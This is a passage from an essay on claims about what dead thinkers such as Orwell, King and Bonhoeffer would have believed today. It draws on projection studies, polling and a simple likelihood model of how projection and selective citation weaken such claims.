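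Beaulieu's reply helps the claimant a little, because Orwell's ideals included changing his mind when events proved him wrong. He listed "a power of facing unpleasant facts" among his gifts, and in the winter of 1944 he admitted that he had held on to his hopes of a British revolution long after he should have seen they were mistaken. It would therefore be in character for Orwell to give up a belief because the facts were against it, but not to give up socialism because the claimant finds it foolish.

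If we leave Orwell's beliefs as they were when he died, we preserve his authority, but on a subject he knew nothing about. He had never heard of the hydrogen bomb, so he isn't worth consulting on what to do with one. If he had lived, he would have corrected his beliefs by the same methods that made him worth reading. His opinion would then have been well worth having, but it is also the one we are least able to work out.

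Claimants can hide this difficulty by switching readings partway through. They quote the record, which is evidence about the unchanged Orwell, and then present their conclusion as the verdict of an Orwell who understands the present. Listeners may unknowingly help them because, as Lewis notes, cooperative people tend to interpret a vague counterfactual in whatever way gives the speaker a chance of being right.

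### Questions with clear answers

Defenders can reply that only some counterfactuals are hopeless. Lewis himself thought that many are "as unquestionably true as counterfactuals ever get". Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland, campaigned against it for decades and died in 1895. If Maryland had tried to bring slavery back in 1905, he would have opposed it. This holds whether we imagine him as he was in 1895, fully informed about 1905, or living on to eighty-seven in any way that was at all likely. Someone could invent a stroke that turned him into a supporter of slavery, but that possibility is too far-fetched to count against the claim.

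Quine left room for such cases. He thought there was no sharp boundary between better and worse counterfactuals, and that the most respectable ones describe dispositions. We can say that a dry lump of sugar would dissolve in water because sugar has a lasting structure that makes it dissolve. Human character is less reliable than the structure of sugar, but Douglass's hatred of slavery was about as lasting as a human trait can be, and it alone settles the question about Maryland.

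This suggests a practical test, which is to ask all three versions of the thinker the question and see whether their answers match. All three Orwells would have opposed the Soviet practice, in the 1960s and 1970s, of locking dissidents in psychiatric hospitals: Orwell as he was in 1950, Orwell as an informed observer, and Orwell after nearly any further thirty years one can plausibly imagine for him. Their answers differ on disarmament, because two of his lasting traits favor opposite positions. He despised giving way to dictators, but he also feared weapons that only great states could build. Questions about which party a thinker would now support usually fail the test as well, since the parties have changed and the thinker would have too.

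Less specific claims are also more likely to be true. Courtauld guessed that Orwell would have been equally reluctant to side with the Conservative supporters of deterrence and with Bruce Kent, the priest who ran CND. That leaves open how Orwell would have voted, and it is true of far more of the ways his life might have gone than a claim that he would have voted for either side. Orwell was similarly careful when he extrapolated from Gandhi, about a year after Gandhi's assassination. He asked whether generous gestures work on whole nations, or on Hitler, and wrote that Gandhi "would have been ready to give honest consideration" to such questions, but he didn't guess at Gandhi's answers. A few lines later he called it certain that a government under Churchill would have handled Indian independence differently, which was also a safe claim because Churchill had fought Indian self-government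 for years.

Where the three versions disagree, a claimant can still say "probably". Orwell would *probably* have opposed disarmament if he opposes it in most of the lives he might have led, even if he supports it in others. That claim can be true when the unqualified "would have" is false, and evidence can make it more or less likely. It is well supported for 1951, when Stalin was alive and Orwell's remarks about trustfulness were six years old. But each later year gives him more chances to come to support disarmament, as Foot and Russell did, and by 1983 it is hard to put the odds that he would have opposed it much above even.

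## Whether the claim reports the thinker's view or the speaker's

A guess from Orwell's record about what he would have thought of nuclear disarmament in 1983 has little better than even odds of being right, yet Podhoretz was sure of the answer. His certainty can't have come from the record alone, and the most likely other source is his own opinion of disarmament. Psychologists use the word *projection* for attributing one's own views to someone else. People who project can search a writer's books in good faith and not notice that the views they find there are their own.

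Even if there is a fact about what Orwell would have thought, a claimant who would have said the same thing whatever the record contained can't inform readers of it. Walton's question about trustworthiness concerned Orwell, but readers of an extrapolated endorsement also depend on the claimant's reliability. Researchers can measure how closely people's guesses about a revered figure follow their own opinions, and most of this work has been on Jesus and God.

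### What American Christians think Jesus would say

Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012), in *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, surveyed 1,256 members of an online panel, 787 of whom called themselves Christian. The Christians rated their own politics from 1 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), and then rated the views they thought Jesus would express if he were alive today. The researchers dropped people who rated Fox News as more liberal than CNN, since they had probably misread the questions or were joking. When comparing liberals with conservatives, they also left out anyone at the exact midpoint. The average ratings were:

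| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own views | 20.75 | 77.09 | 56.34 |
| Jesus's views | 26.98 | 72.82 | 45.84 |

The paper's text swaps the two gaps, but subtraction confirms the figures here. Liberals' and conservatives' average ratings of Jesus were about four-fifths as far apart as their average ratings of themselves. Wherever a contemporary Jesus would belong on the scale, at least one group's average must be off by about 23 points or more. The correlation between people's own ratings and their ratings of Jesus was 0.70, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one.

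The pattern held on specific issues. On taxing the rich to help the poor, liberals and conservatives differed by 44.76 points in their own views and by 42.60 in the views they attributed to Jesus. On gay marriage, the figures were 54.43 and 45.37.

But people's answers for Jesus also differed from their own. Conservatives admitted that Jesus would be more liberal than they were on taxes and the treatment of illegal immigrants, and liberals that he would be more conservative than they were on abortion and gay marriage. Across the four issues, the average Protestant placed Jesus about 19 points from their own position, and the average Catholic about 24. Some of that distance came from exaggeration, with liberals placing Jesus to the left of themselves on taxes and immigration, and conservatives placing him to the right of themselves on abortion and gay marriage. Ross and colleagues had predicted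 this because they thought people idealise Jesus and know they fall short of him.

The survey also asked whether Jesus's teachings on personal morality or on caring for the less fortunate mattered more to being a good Christian. Half the liberals and two-thirds of the conservatives called them equally important. Of all liberals, 40.7% picked caring and 9.1% picked morality, while 13.6% of conservatives picked caring and 20.6% picked morality. So a liberal can concede that Jesus would disagree with them about abortion and still feel close to him, by deciding that he cared more about other things. People who claim Orwell's support can likewise treat his anti-communism as central and his socialism as a habit of his generation, or the reverse.

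Other polling confirms that people will admit to disagreeing with Jesus. Religion News Service's *POLL* describes a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in which 48% supported legal abortion but only 20% thought Jesus would. So at least 28% of those surveyed supported it without thinking Jesus would. For the death penalty for murderers, the figures were 58% and 34%. For universal healthcare they were almost equal, at 56% and 55%, but these totals don't show how many individuals gave the same answer for Jesus as for themselves.

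### Which came first

We would expect a correlation of 0.70 if people projected their politics onto Jesus, but it could also arise if they took their politics from him. Suppose a woman reads in Matthew's Gospel that whatever people do for "the least of these" they do for Jesus. She concludes that he would tax the rich, and starts voting for candidates who promise to. Her rating of Jesus would then match her rating of herself without any projection.

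Her church could also have shaped both ratings. A boy in a conservative congregation may learn from the same preacher that taxes are too high and that Jesus wanted charity to be voluntary. Ross and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say that their survey can't separate the possibilities.

One of their results fits either account. The correlation was 0.76 among people who called Christianity very central to their identity and 0.55 among the rest. The researchers had expected this because their theory rests on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Someone who cares a great deal about Jesus has more to gain from believing that he agrees, but is also more likely to follow him.

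*In Our Own Image* (Perry, Grubbs and Schleifer, 2024) tried to determine whether people's claims about Jesus's politics reflect his views or their own. The researchers asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to place Jesus on a scale from 1 (extremely left-wing) to 10 (extremely right-wing). If people adjust their politics to match Jesus, the link between their own politics and where they place him should be strongest among the devout and weak among people who have no wish to follow him. But the link was about as strong among lukewarm Christians as among devout ones, and it also appeared among non-Christians, including atheists and agnostics, who tended to place Jesus further left.

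The study measured people's own ideology on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. With other characteristics held equal, each step to the right was associated with placing Jesus about 0.72 points further right among Christians and 0.46 among non-Christians. Across the whole scale, the difference was nearly three points for Christians and nearly two for everyone else. Perry and colleagues describe the two patterns as nearly identical. That slightly overstates the similarity for ideology, but another predictor offset the difference. Support for Christian nationalism, the view that the United States should be officially Christian in its laws and institutions, was associated with placing Jesus further right in both groups, and somewhat more strongly among non-Christians.

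An atheist doesn't vote for the Democrats out of obedience to Jesus, so the study is stronger evidence of projection than the survey of Christians was. It isn't proof, as the researchers say. The atheist might, for instance, have picked up a left-wing picture of Jesus from friends in the same party. But the claim would still hardly be a report of Jesus's view, since taking a view from friends is no closer to reading the Gospels than projecting one's own.

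### Changing people's minds and asking again

A better test of causation is to change people's own opinions and see whether their estimates of the revered figure's opinions change too. *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (Epley, Converse and colleagues, 2009) did this in two of its seven studies.

The first four studies surveyed Boston rail commuters, University of Chicago students and a national sample of online respondents. Participants gave their own view on an issue and estimated the views of God and of other people, including Bill Gates, the baseball player Barry Bonds, President George W. Bush and the average American. Participants' own beliefs matched their estimates of God's beliefs more closely than their estimates of anyone else's.

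In one of the experiments, participants wrote a speech for or against the death penalty and delivered it to a video camera. Giving such a speech tends to pull speakers towards the side they argue for. The researchers measured beliefs before and after the speech. Participants' estimates of God's view shifted with their own views, while their estimates of other people's views moved less consistently. Participants had learned nothing new about God's view between the two questionnaires, so the change in their estimates must have come from the change in their own beliefs. This is much stronger evidence than any survey, but the shift was small and took place in a laboratory, and the experiment doesn't show where people got their original beliefs.

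In the seventh study, brain scans showed that thinking about God's beliefs activated many of the same regions as thinking about one's own. This fits the other results but adds little, because two lines of thought can use the same parts of the brain and still reach different conclusions.

In *Study*, a University of Chicago news release on the research, the researchers compare God's supposed beliefs to a compass. A real compass points north whichever way its owner turns, but inferences about God may "point people further in whatever direction they are already facing". The researchers add that God's presumed beliefs might still guide people who are unsure what they think.

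### From God to Orwell

These results don't apply directly to secular thinkers, partly because believers have a good reason to assume that God agrees with them. If God is never wrong, and I become convinced that the death penalty is wrong, I have to conclude that God thinks so too. The same is true of Jesus for Christians who believe he was divine. Their estimates should follow their own opinions, and calling this projection makes a valid inference sound like a mistake. The atheists who placed Jesus on the left can't justify their estimates this way, and neither can Podhoretz, since nobody believes Orwell was infallible.

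A weaker version of the inference does apply to Orwell. Suppose an admirer thinks that Orwell was usually right about tyranny and that a certain war against a tyrant is just. She can then reasonably think it somewhat more likely that Orwell would have supported the war. But she can't offer his support as evidence that the war is just, because she inferred it partly from her own belief that the war is just. Anyone who accepts her argument counts her opinion twice.

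The Gospels contain nothing about immigration law, whereas Orwell left hundreds of dated essays, reviews and letters about the politics of his time. A fuller record should leave less room for projection, though it also gives a determined reader more passages to choose from. Podhoretz also spent longer on his essay than someone on a train spends on a questionnaire about Jesus. It is harder to say whether the extra time made him less likely to project his own views, since he may have spent much of it looking for support for them.

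People's estimates of God's views were closer to their own views than their estimates of Gates's and Bush's were. But Bush was a president who announced his positions on television. If a dead writer never mentioned the question, people's estimates of the writer's view would probably be closer to their own than their estimates of Bush's were, though not as close as their estimates of God's.

Experiments with secular figures show that admiration by itself can make people assume agreement. Turnbull-Dugarte and Wagner (2025), in *Heroes and villains*, showed 3,200 people in the United States and Britain pairs of film and television characters, such as Iron Man, Dobby the house-elf and Scar from *The Lion King*, and asked which character in each pair was more likely to vote for a named party. Participants assigned their own party to heroes about 20 percentage points more often than to villains.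 The gap was 21 points among people strongly attached to their party and 13 among those least attached. A separate test confirmed that supporters of different parties agreed on who the heroes and villains were.

Turnbull-Dugarte and Wagner ran a second experiment that was closer to ordinary politics. They had 1,617 British participants read about a local councillor who had either stolen money from a charity or donated money to it. The text didn't mention a party, but the researchers then asked which party the councillor had represented. Among participants who named one, 60% of those who had read about the donor chose their own party, against 26% of those who had read about the thief. Because the researchers had assigned the stories at random, the councillor's conduct must have caused the difference. They also found that people were more eager to assign the thief to the other side than to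 claim the donor for their own. Mary McCarthy similarly criticised Orwell by imagining him defending the Vietnam War.

More encouragingly, about 85% of participants in the second experiment named no party at first and correctly said that they didn't know or didn't remember seeing the information. When the researchers pressed them to guess, their guesses followed the same pattern, and over the whole sample participants assigned their own party to the donor 75% of the time and to the thief 22% of the time. People may be much better at admitting ignorance than at guessing without bias, and someone who writes an essay called "If Orwell Were Alive Today" has already chosen to guess.

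Unlike the characters and the councillor, the American founders had a political record that people could check their views against, and pollsters have asked about them for years. *At 250 Years, 77% Say U.S. Founders Would Be Disappointed* (Kemp, 2026) reports on a Gallup question about whether the signers of the Declaration of Independence would be pleased with how the country has turned out. In 2013, under President Obama, 42% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans said yes. By June 2026, with a Republican in the White House, the figures were 13% and 25%, a reversal that Axios (2026) also noted. In an earlier Gallup poll, during George W. Bush's presidency, Republicans were more positive than Democrats, by 57% to 49%.

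The country changed between 2013 and 2026 while the signers' writings did not, and a Democrat might sincerely say that Jefferson would have preferred Obama's America to Trump's. But Republicans looking at the same country in the same years came to the opposite view, and each party thought the founders would judge the country more favorably when its own side was in power. The simplest explanation is that many people report their own mood as Jefferson's opinion.

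But party explains only part of the answers. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *New polls show Americans’ complicated feelings about the country, 250 years on*, points out that the pessimism of 2026 is largely bipartisan and matches a sour public mood. People could be projecting that mood onto the signers. The same article quotes a historian, Tim Naftali, who thinks the signers would mostly be astonished at how powerful, diverse and rich the country has become. That answer is much easier to support from what the signers knew in 1776 than "pleased" or "disappointed".

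Hitchens claimed Orwell first for the socialists and later for the Iraq war, a single case that resembles the speech experiment. He could truthfully reply that hatred of totalitarianism lay behind both positions and that Orwell shared it. But when a claimant's politics change and the views he attributes to the thinker change with them, readers have some reason to suspect that those views are the claimant's own.

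### What a claim is worth if the claimant may be projecting

We can estimate how much projection weakens an extrapolated endorsement. Suppose we already know that a claimant believes some conclusion C. With probability *p*, the claimant projects their own view onto the thinker and says that the thinker would have agreed, whatever the record contains. Otherwise the claimant reads the record accurately and says that the thinker would have agreed only if the record favours C. The record favours C with probability *a* if C is true and *b* if C is false, and *a* is larger than *b* for a thinker with good judgment.

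If C is true, we hear the claim with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*. If C is false, we hear it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the claim is if C is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = [*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

For example, a thinker with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3 would have an impressive record on political questions. The last column of the table is for a reader who gave C a 50% chance before hearing the claim.

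| Chance of projection (*p*) | Chance of the claim if C is true | Chance of the claim if C is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 1.69 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 58% |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 54% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

A perfectly accurate claimant moves the reader from 50% to 73%. A claimant who projects seven times in ten moves the reader only to 54%, because projection mostly adds false alarms. It raises the chance of hearing the claim when C is false from 30% to 79%, but when C is true the chance was already 80% and can't rise much further. Even projecting only three times in ten removes ten of the 23 points that a perfectly accurate claimant adds.

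These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Orwell or anyone else. A sceptic who thinks Orwell is no guide to the 1980s would set *a* equal to *b*, making the ratio 1 however honest the claimant was. The survey correlation of 0.70 should not be used as *p*, because it measures how closely two sets of ratings line up across many people, whereas *p* is the chance that a particular claimant would have claimed the thinker regardless of the record. If every Christian had taken their politics from an accurate reading of the Gospels, the correlation would be high and *p* would be zero. The value of *p* must vary a good deal between claimants, and readers have to estimate it from how the claimant argues (or, for an AI system that tends to echo its users, from how it was built).

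By the same reasoning, a claim keeps its value when it goes against the speaker's own view. Suppose someone who opposes C says the thinker would have supported it. Projection would have led this person to say the reverse, so the admission must have come from reading the record. Its probability is (1 − *p*)*a* if C is true and (1 − *p*)*b* if C is false. The factor 1 − *p* cancels, leaving a ratio of *a*/*b*, or 2.67, however prone the speaker is to projection, as long as *p* is less than 1.

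Russell Kirk's remark that claiming Orwell for the right is an abuse is valuable because Kirk was a conservative and had something to gain from the opposite answer. A reader in 1983 could have learned more about Orwell's likely allegiance from Kirk's reluctance to claim him than from Podhoretz's certainty. This reasoning fails for speakers who dislike the thinker, because they may want to place him among their opponents, as McCarthy perhaps did.

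### Choosing the thinker who agrees

Someone who never projects their own views onto a thinker can still mislead readers by choosing which thinker to cite. A writer who wants to argue for a war against a dictator might look through the works of Orwell, Bertrand Russell, Albert Camus, Simone Weil and Hannah Arendt. If only Camus supports the case, the article will be about him, and every sentence in it may be accurate.

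To see how much this matters, keep *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, set *p* to zero, and suppose that the five records are independent of one another. If C is true, the chance that none of the five favours it is 0.2 multiplied by itself five times, which is almost nothing. If C is false, the chance that none favours it is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, or about 17%. So the claimant finds a supporter 83% of the time even when C is false, and the likelihood ratio is

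(1 − 0.2⁵) / (1 − 0.7⁵) = 1.20

This moves a reader from 50% to about 55%. An honest scholar who can choose freely among five thinkers is therefore about as informative as a claimant who has only one thinker and projects their own view onto that thinker seven times in ten. The likelihood ratio is 1.88 if the scholar has only two thinkers to choose from, and 1.03 with ten.

The information is lost because readers don't hear about the other four. If the claimant reported all five and four of them favoured C, the ratio would be about 14, which would move a reader from 50% to about 94%. If only one favoured C, the same reader should drop below 2%. When a claimant says only that Camus would have agreed, readers can't tell which of these cases applies.

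Real thinkers' records aren't independent. Orwell and Camus lived through the same war and loathed the same governments, so their records will often favour the same side. This correlation makes choosing among thinkers less harmful than the calculation suggests, and if all five records always agreed, the choice would do no harm. The correlation also makes four favourable verdicts out of five much less impressive.

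Nobody has to deliberately pick a thinker who agrees with them, either. Five writers might each check whether a favourite author supports the war, and the four who are disappointed write about something else. Readers then see only the confident article by the fifth, who consulted one thinker and reported the result accurately. Over time, a political movement can do the same and end up with heroes who seem to agree with it about everything.

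A claimant can also select within one thinker's works. Orwell wrote a great deal and changed his mind several times, so a claimant can cite the 1942 letter and omit the 1944 column that partly took it back. A critic can catch this by checking the collected edition for passages the claimant left out. Selection among thinkers is harder to catch, because the critic has to think of people the claimant didn't mention. On disarmament in 1983, the obvious omission was Russell, an anti-communist who came to campaign against the bomb.

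## What changes because the dead cannot object

Bertrand Russell lived to ninety-seven and would soon have corrected anyone who claimed in 1960 that he supported nuclear deterrence. If he had died in 1948, before his outlook changed, advocates of a hard line could have quoted him ever since, and nobody would have known that he was going to campaign against the bomb.

When a thinker dies, readers lose the person best placed to correct false claims about his views. This is a loss to readers whether or not such claims also wrong the thinker, which philosophers disagree about.

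### The same misreading in 1949 and 1983

When American reviewers misread *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a rejection of socialism, Orwell issued a denial from his hospital bed. He was dead by the time Podhoretz made a bolder version of the same claim in 1983, and Hitchens answered instead. But readers knew that Hitchens was a socialist who wanted Orwell for his own side, so they could treat his answer as one more opinion about Orwell.

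Orwell's denial also clarified what he had meant. Claims about a person's views are often partly true, and a living person can say which parts are. With Orwell dead, Podhoretz's critics had to infer from evidence such as Orwell's 1945 reply to the Duchess of Atholl that hating Soviet communism had not led him to leave the left.

Living people can change their minds and say so. If Orwell had lived and become a conservative in 1960, he could have announced it, and socialists would have had to stop claiming him. After his death, Podhoretz could say that Orwell would have become a conservative and Hitchens could say that he wouldn't have, and Orwell couldn't contradict either of them.

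The dead cannot contradict anyone, and this affects which claims people make about them. Someone who misreports a living novelist's politics risks being publicly contradicted and looking careless or dishonest, so a campaign that wants her support will usually ask her first. Nobody can ask Orwell, which means even a scrupulous person loses a chance to find out that a claim about him is false.

Silence also means less. Townsend and Lupin, who study how people come to speak for groups, note that a spokesperson can gain authorization simply by taking on the role without anyone objecting. This is reasonable if the members could have objected. Suppose a living person would publicly reject a false claim about her views 80% of the time, and a true one 5% of the time, perhaps to stay out of an argument. Her silence is then 95% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false, a likelihood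 ratio of 4.75. A reader who gave the claim a 50% chance should now give it about 83%. A dead person stays silent in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 50%. (The percentages are only illustrative, and a living person's silence means little if she never heard the claim.)

A living person's denial can be false or ignored. Politicians sometimes disown opinions they hold, and Townsend and Lupin describe people whom outsiders keep treating as spokespersons no matter how often they reject the role. But a reader who suspects a living person of evasion can ask her another question.

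### How conservatives claimed King

When the Senate debated a federal holiday for Martin Luther King in 1983, Jesse Helms of North Carolina held up the bill and accused King of "action-oriented Marxism", though King had disowned Marx in 1967. When a reporter asked President Reagan whether King had communist ties, Reagan replied, "We'll know in about 35 years, won't we?", referring to when the FBI's files on King would open. He had to apologise to King's widow, Coretta Scott King.

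*Claiming Martin Luther King, Jr. for the right* (Polletta and Maresca, 2021) describes how the Reagan administration used King's words against affirmative action, the policy of giving some preference to groups that have suffered discrimination. When Reagan signed the bill creating the King holiday in November 1983, he said that King had awakened "a sense that true justice must be colorblind". In a 1985 radio address, he argued against affirmative action by quoting King's hope, from the 1963 "I Have a Dream" speech, that people would judge his children by their character and not their skin colour. In January 1986 his attorney general, Edwin Meese, proposed ending minority hiring goals for federal contractors and called this "very consistent with what Dr. King had in mind". The argument seems to have started with a 1979 book by Terry Eastland and William Bennett, who both later worked for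 Reagan.

Polletta and Maresca think conservatives succeeded in claiming King partly because he had become popular. Most Americans viewed him unfavourably in the years before his murder. Afterwards, textbooks and news magazines presented him as a man who had changed white Southerners' hearts by moral appeal, a version of King that almost anyone could agree with. Conservatives also had new think tanks to spread their interpretation. They never tried to claim Malcolm X, although he had preached self-help and black enterprise, because the public still thought him too radical.

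Donald's explanation of Lincoln's popularity was similar, and it suggests that King's death helped the people who claimed his support in two ways. He could no longer contradict them, and he had stopped saying things that made him unpopular. If King had lived and spent the 1970s demanding a guaranteed income, he would have been much less useful to Reagan, even if he had never commented on Reagan's speeches.

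Polletta and Maresca say that King's record on race-conscious policy is ambiguous, probably on purpose, and that he more often asked for programmes to help poor people of every race. But in 1964 he called for a government programme of "special, compensatory measures" and praised India for giving Dalits preference in college admissions. In 1967 he wrote that giving a man his due "may often mean giving him special treatment". He never used the line about character to argue against such policies.

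### The Proposition 209 commercial

In 1996 Californians voted on Proposition 209, a ban on preferences by race or sex in public employment, contracting and education. The state Republican Party prepared a television commercial with eight seconds of King's speech. Coretta Scott King responded that her husband had "supported the concept of affirmative action", and that people who suggested otherwise were misrepresenting his beliefs. Ward Connerly, the black businessman who chaired the campaign for the measure, had no part in the commercial but defended the right to quote King. "He belongs to all of us," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 209 Backer Defends Use of King in Ad*.

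Polletta and Maresca write that the King family got the party to pull the ad by threatening to sue. But the Los Angeles Times reported at the time, in *GOP Pulls King Segment From TV Ad for Prop. 209*, that the party cut only the clip and planned to spend at least $2 million broadcasting the rest. The threatened suit was over copyright. The state chairman, John Herrington, said the party had paid $1,600 for the footage and that its lawyers thought the estate's copyright covered only commercial use. He dropped the clip to avoid litigation but still considered King's words appropriate for the ad.

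The estate therefore kept the recording out of the broadcast commercial but did not get a correction. Copyright was unlikely to produce one, since it lets an owner block a fair quotation as easily as a misleading one. Conservatives also kept making the argument. In August 1997, Jesse Jackson marked the speech's anniversary with a march against Proposition 209. Alt (1997), in *Remembering Dr. King's Dream*, found the choice of occasion ironic because King had asked in that speech for people to be judged by their character.

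Claiming King's support did hurt the party somewhat. Connerly had said he would not have put King in the commercial because it would energise opponents, and in an interview that Capitol Weekly published as *WARD CONNERLY PART3* (2024) he was still calling the party inept for doing so. But the harm depended on King having a widow, an estate and living former colleagues who could attract reporters, and a thinker who died two centuries ago has nobody like that.

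The best correction came from King's own words. *Dr. King*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argued that Californians didn't need Connerly to interpret King when they could read him, and printed several passages. In one, King says that a society that has done something special against black people for centuries "must now do something special" for them. In another, from a sermon he gave four days before his death, he mocks the idea that people the country had kept in slavery should lift themselves by their own bootstraps.

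Connerly later gave a better argument. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he conceded that King would probably have supported affirmative action in the 1960s, but thought that if King were alive today he would say, "We're beyond that now." Connerly was accepting the passages in the newspaper and claiming that King would have changed his mind. If King were alive, he could confirm or reject that claim. Because he isn't, the best available check is the reason he gave for special treatment, that black Americans' conditions of life were "still far from equal" despite new laws. When Californians voted in 1996, black Americans were more than twice as likely as white Americans to be poor. King might have come to prefer help based on income alone, which he often recommended, but by his own standard the country was not yet beyond the problem.

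### What Bonhoeffer's relatives can say for him

Coretta Scott King was giving ordinary testimony about what her husband had believed during their marriage. Relatives often go further than such testimony. The Nazis executed Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German pastor and theologian, in April 1945 for his part in a conspiracy against Hitler. A bestselling 2010 biography by the American writer Eric Metaxas presented him as close to a modern evangelical, and Metaxas later cited the book when he compared President Biden to Hitler.

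On 17 October 2024, less than three weeks before the American presidential election, Bonhoeffer's relatives published a protest. The Other Cheek's *Dietrich Bonhoeffer family protests against Eric Metaxas’ film, book and US Presidential election commentary* reprints it with the names of 86 of the 100 adult descendants of his siblings, who signed it. (Church Times notes that he had no children.) The relatives wrote that he would never have seen himself as associated with Christian nationalists and "would have strongly and loudly condemned these attitudes".

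That is also an extrapolation, even though it comes from Bonhoeffer's relatives. The signatories do have some evidence, since they grew up hearing their families talk about the resistance. One of them, the conductor Christoph von Dohnányi, was a nephew who was fifteen when Bonhoeffer died. But many belong to later generations and learned about him from the same few people, so the 86 signatures are much weaker evidence than 86 independent witnesses would be. *We condemn the political appropriation of Dietrich Bonhoeffer* (2024), a statement from Bonhoeffer House, the family home in Berlin that is now a memorial, backed the letter. Tobias Korenke, a great-nephew, signed both.

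The relatives also had political views, and their letter appealed directly to American voters. Blake reports in *Why some say an anti-Nazi pastor executed by Hitler has become a hero* that Metaxas called it "preposterous" and said it is human nature "to project your thinking on that figure". That warning fairly applies to both the relatives and Metaxas. Korenke says in the interview *He was opposed to any form of nationalism* that Metaxas accused the family of being exactly the kind of people Bonhoeffer had fought against.

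Scholars are more likely than most relatives to know the whole record. Eight scholars and church leaders issued their own statement, which The Other Cheek also prints. They quote a sermon Bonhoeffer gave in New York in 1930, which said that if God's people were united, "no nationalism, no hate of races or classes" could carry out its designs. They add that he supported the coup against Hitler but refused to offer a Christian justification for it. This is better evidence than a family's memories because anyone can look it up.

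But scholars extrapolate too. Asked what Bonhoeffer would do about the quarrel over his name, Nadine Hamilton of the International Bonhoeffer Society said in The World's *The tug-of-war over an anti-Nazi pastor’s legacy* (2025) that he would look for common ground and not pick a fight. His relatives expected him to condemn people loudly. He might have done both, but these are rather different predictions from people on the same side. Blake reports that conservative scholars, in turn, complain that the left ignores Bonhoeffer's view that abortion was murder.

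The record supports the relatives on nationalism, but it can't settle the part of the dispute that matters most to voters, because both sides agree that Bonhoeffer opposed the Nazis and disagree about who resembles them now. Austin Kreutz, a Michigan pastor who runs a think tank named after Bonhoeffer, told The World that he sees parallels between Nazi brownshirts and demonstrators who burn Teslas. The comparison is weak because of facts about today's demonstrators, and neither a nephew nor an editor of Bonhoeffer's works has special knowledge of those facts.

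### Whether anyone can harm Orwell now

If Podhoretz was wrong about Orwell, he misled his readers, but it is less clear that he harmed Orwell, who had been dead for thirty-three years.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that death is nothing to us, because we no longer exist when it comes. On this view, only someone who exists can be harmed, so nothing can harm the dead. Geoffrey Scarre stresses in *Speaking of the Dead* (2012) that the difficulty goes beyond the dead being unaware. A man whose friends betray him is worse off even if he never finds out, but he still exists when they betray him.

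The philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg, writing in 1984, replied that the victim is the person who was once alive. Hauskeller (2017) illustrates the intuition behind Pitcher's view with someone who spends a lifetime writing a masterpiece that is destroyed soon after the author's death, before anyone has read it. It seems reasonable to call that a misfortune for the author. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) explains that later events determine whether our present desires will be fulfilled. If someone is going to slander me after my death, it is already true that my desire for a lasting good name will fail, and I am worse off for as long as I have that desire.

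Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* compares harming the dead to reaching back through the decades to punch great-granddad on the nose. Scarre answers that a later event can change what an earlier effort amounted to without causing anything in the past. For example, a student who works late for an exam and then fails it was studying in vain all along, though he couldn't have known it that night.

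Most of this debate is about slander, whereas a false endorsement usually flatters. Podhoretz's essay praised Orwell and may well have raised his standing with conservatives. So if it harmed him, it must have damaged something other than his reputation, most likely the cause he worked for, democratic socialism. If Podhoretz was wrong, he used Orwell's name against a cause Orwell cared about until he died. The Associated Press's invented diary, with its notes on jogging, did not use anyone's name against a cause they cared about.

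Critics have two good replies. The first is Partridge's argument that thwarting a desire harms people only while they still have it, and Orwell's desires ended when he died in 1950. Derek Parfit answered that only some desires depend on our continuing to have them. A father's desire that his daughter be happy after his death, for example, doesn't depend on his being alive to want it. The second reply comes from the philosopher David Velleman, who objects that how well someone is doing now is a fact about the present, not about its relation to the future. That is harder to answer, because it is strange to say that a magazine article in 1983 made Orwell worse off in 1949.

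A person might also be wronged without being harmed, and Partridge accepted that this is true of the dead. Kant thought that slandering the dead wrongs them and that anyone may defend them, but he admitted that he couldn't explain how this was possible. If he was right, Hitchens needed no family connection to answer on Orwell's behalf.

We can condemn a knowingly false endorsement without settling whether the dead can be wronged, because it wrongs the audience. As Scarre says, someone who slanders the dead manipulates the beliefs of living people. A Californian who voted for Proposition 209 because she wrongly believed that King would have wanted it had a complaint of her own, which even an Epicurean can accept. The wrong to the audience also explains why misleading millions of voters is worse than misleading a dinner guest. Claimed endorsements can also put people outside the audience at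 risk. Paul Hill, who killed a doctor and a volunteer at a Florida abortion clinic in 1994, cited Bonhoeffer in defence of such attacks.

Scarre doesn't think concern for the living is enough, because people who slander a dead man are attacking him and not merely his audience. The audience's complaint leaves out the feeling that Orwell himself deserved better. Pitcher and Feinberg can account for that feeling because we know Orwell minded. Their view gives much less protection to thinkers who didn't care what strangers would make of them, and Scarre suspects that few people care what anyone will think of them centuries later.

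### Who can accept or reject the claim

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for other people, especially those less privileged than the speaker, and by what criteria. Refusing to speak for others also has drawbacks. The German edition, *Das Problem, für andere zu sprechen*, includes the story of a theorist who was due to lecture on the politics of postmodernism. He announced that, as a white man, he didn't feel able to speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and he lectured on architecture instead. This disappointed the audience, which included many of the people whose perspectives he had declined to represent.

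Silence about the dead can do similar harm. If King's colleagues had refused to say what he would have thought, Reagan's interpretation would have gone unanswered. But unlike King, the women in that lecture hall could have told the speaker where he was wrong, and speakers who know they can be corrected usually take more care.

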